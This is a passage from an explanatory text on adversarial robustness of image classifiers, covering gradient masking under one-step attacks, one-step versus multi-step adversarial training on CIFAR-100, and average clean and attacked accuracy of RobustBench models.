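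A network with one input shows how a single step can mislead. Suppose its score is

1 + 0.1x − 5 × max(0, x − 0.2)

and a positive score is correct. At x = 0 the gradient is 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 moves down to x = −0.5, where the score is still 0.95. Moving up to x = 0.5 would have lowered it to −0.45. The slope at the original input gives no hint of the steep drop beyond 0.2. Training against one-step attacks can reward a network for having this shape, because it makes the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples.

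The effect of further steps is also evidence about the linear explanation. If a network were linear throughout the perturbation budget, the first step would already do the most damage possible, and further steps would add none. Any extra damage they do comes from the network's curvature.

The size of the budget matters here. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares an improved one-step training method with a multi-step one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The table gives the resulting networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of attacks.

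| ℓ∞ budget | Trained against one-step attacks | Trained against multi-step attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| 12/255 | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| 16/255 | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| 32/255 | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Training with the linear approximation worked almost as well as training with the multi-step attack at the smaller budgets, but it gave no protection at 32/255. A modified one-step method, designed to prevent this kind of collapse, recovered most of the difference and reached 3.5%.

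### How robust are deep classifiers now?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack. The newest of these models date from 2024. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy these models lose on average on unchanged images, compared with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

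| Images and budget | Models | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, under attack | Accuracy lost to robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

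The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unchanged photographs correctly and 75.28% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. This is much better than the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0% under attack. But an attacker can still flip about a fifth of the robust model's correct answers with a budget an eighth as large as the one in the MNIST experiments. The robust model is also less accurate on unchanged photographs than the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5%.

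The figures in the last column are rough. For about half of the models, Bunzel couldn't find the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design and used a related network instead. With exact matches only, the average loss of accuracy ranged from 4 to 14 points across the four benchmarks. Two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by about 0.4 points each, so robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy.

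Salvatore and colleagues consider the problem unsolved after more than a decade of work, because the changes that fool even the best networks don't fool people. They point out that a measured robust accuracy such as 75.28% is only an upper limit, since an undiscovered attack could lower it.
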